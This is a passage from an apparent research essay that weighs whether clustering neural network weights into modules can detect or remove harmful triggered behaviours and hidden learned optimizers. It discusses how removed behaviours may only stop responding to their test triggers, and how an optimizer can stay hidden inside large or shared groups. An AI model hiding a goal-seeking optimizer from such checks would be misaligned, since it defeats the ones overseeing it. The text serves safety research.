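Finally, the behavior must not return when engineers retrain the network. If it helped the network do well on the original training task, more training on that task would probably reinforce it again. Retraining on different data might avoid this, if the behavior does not also improve performance on the new data.

These assumptions could all hold for some behavior in some network, and they would be worth testing where researchers have deliberately trained a network to show a behavior and know how to trigger it. The evidence from clusterability weakly supports the first assumption and does little to support the others.

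*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* suggests that clustering could help people correct undesirable parts of what a network has learned or, if they cannot, decide not to deploy it. But its warning about an "invalid sense of assurance" applies to removing modules.

For instance, engineers might remove a group, repeat their tests and find that the harmful behavior no longer appears. The network may have lost the ability to behave that way, or it may only have stopped responding to the triggers in the tests. A diagram of a neatly removed module could make the first explanation seem more certain than it is. Before trusting the result, the engineers should try to bring the behavior back with new inputs and a little retraining. They should also remove random groups of the same size for comparison, because damage to almost any part of a network can disrupt a delicate behavior.

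### What a negative result would show

Safety researchers worry about learned optimization, in which a network has learned to search for actions that achieve some goal of its own. This is one way goal misgeneralization could arise. If clustering finds nothing unusual in a network, can we conclude that the network contains no hidden optimizer?

A negative result would show that, for the chosen graph and number of groups, the algorithm found no better division in the trained network than in its shuffled copies. This would be some evidence against a large optimizer with few connections to the rest of the network, because the algorithm should usually find such a part. Engineers would also be unable to use this method to choose a part to remove.

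But an optimizer doesn't have to be a separate part of the network. It could use neurons that also do other things, or combinations of neurons that can't be separated by sorting individual neurons into groups. Patil and colleagues trained networks that performed two unrelated tasks perfectly without separating them in their weights, so this kind of analysis can miss even independent computations. An optimizer that has to use the network's knowledge of the world would probably be even more strongly connected to the rest of the network.

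A small optimizer could also remain hidden inside a larger group. If an algorithm divides a network of millions of neurons into 12 groups, most of the groups will probably be very large. A few hundred neurons that carry out a search might be strongly connected to each other and still not form a separate group. Increasing the number of groups might isolate them, but the analyst would then have many more groups to examine and no way to recognize the optimizer from its weights alone.

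The existing results are even less informative about this danger, because Filan and colleagues measured mostly image classifiers. These networks have no obvious need to plan, so whether they cluster is weak evidence of how weights are arranged in a network that does plan. The first useful test would be on a network already known to contain a learned search. If clustering failed to separate the search there, a negative result on an unfamiliar system would provide almost no reassurance.
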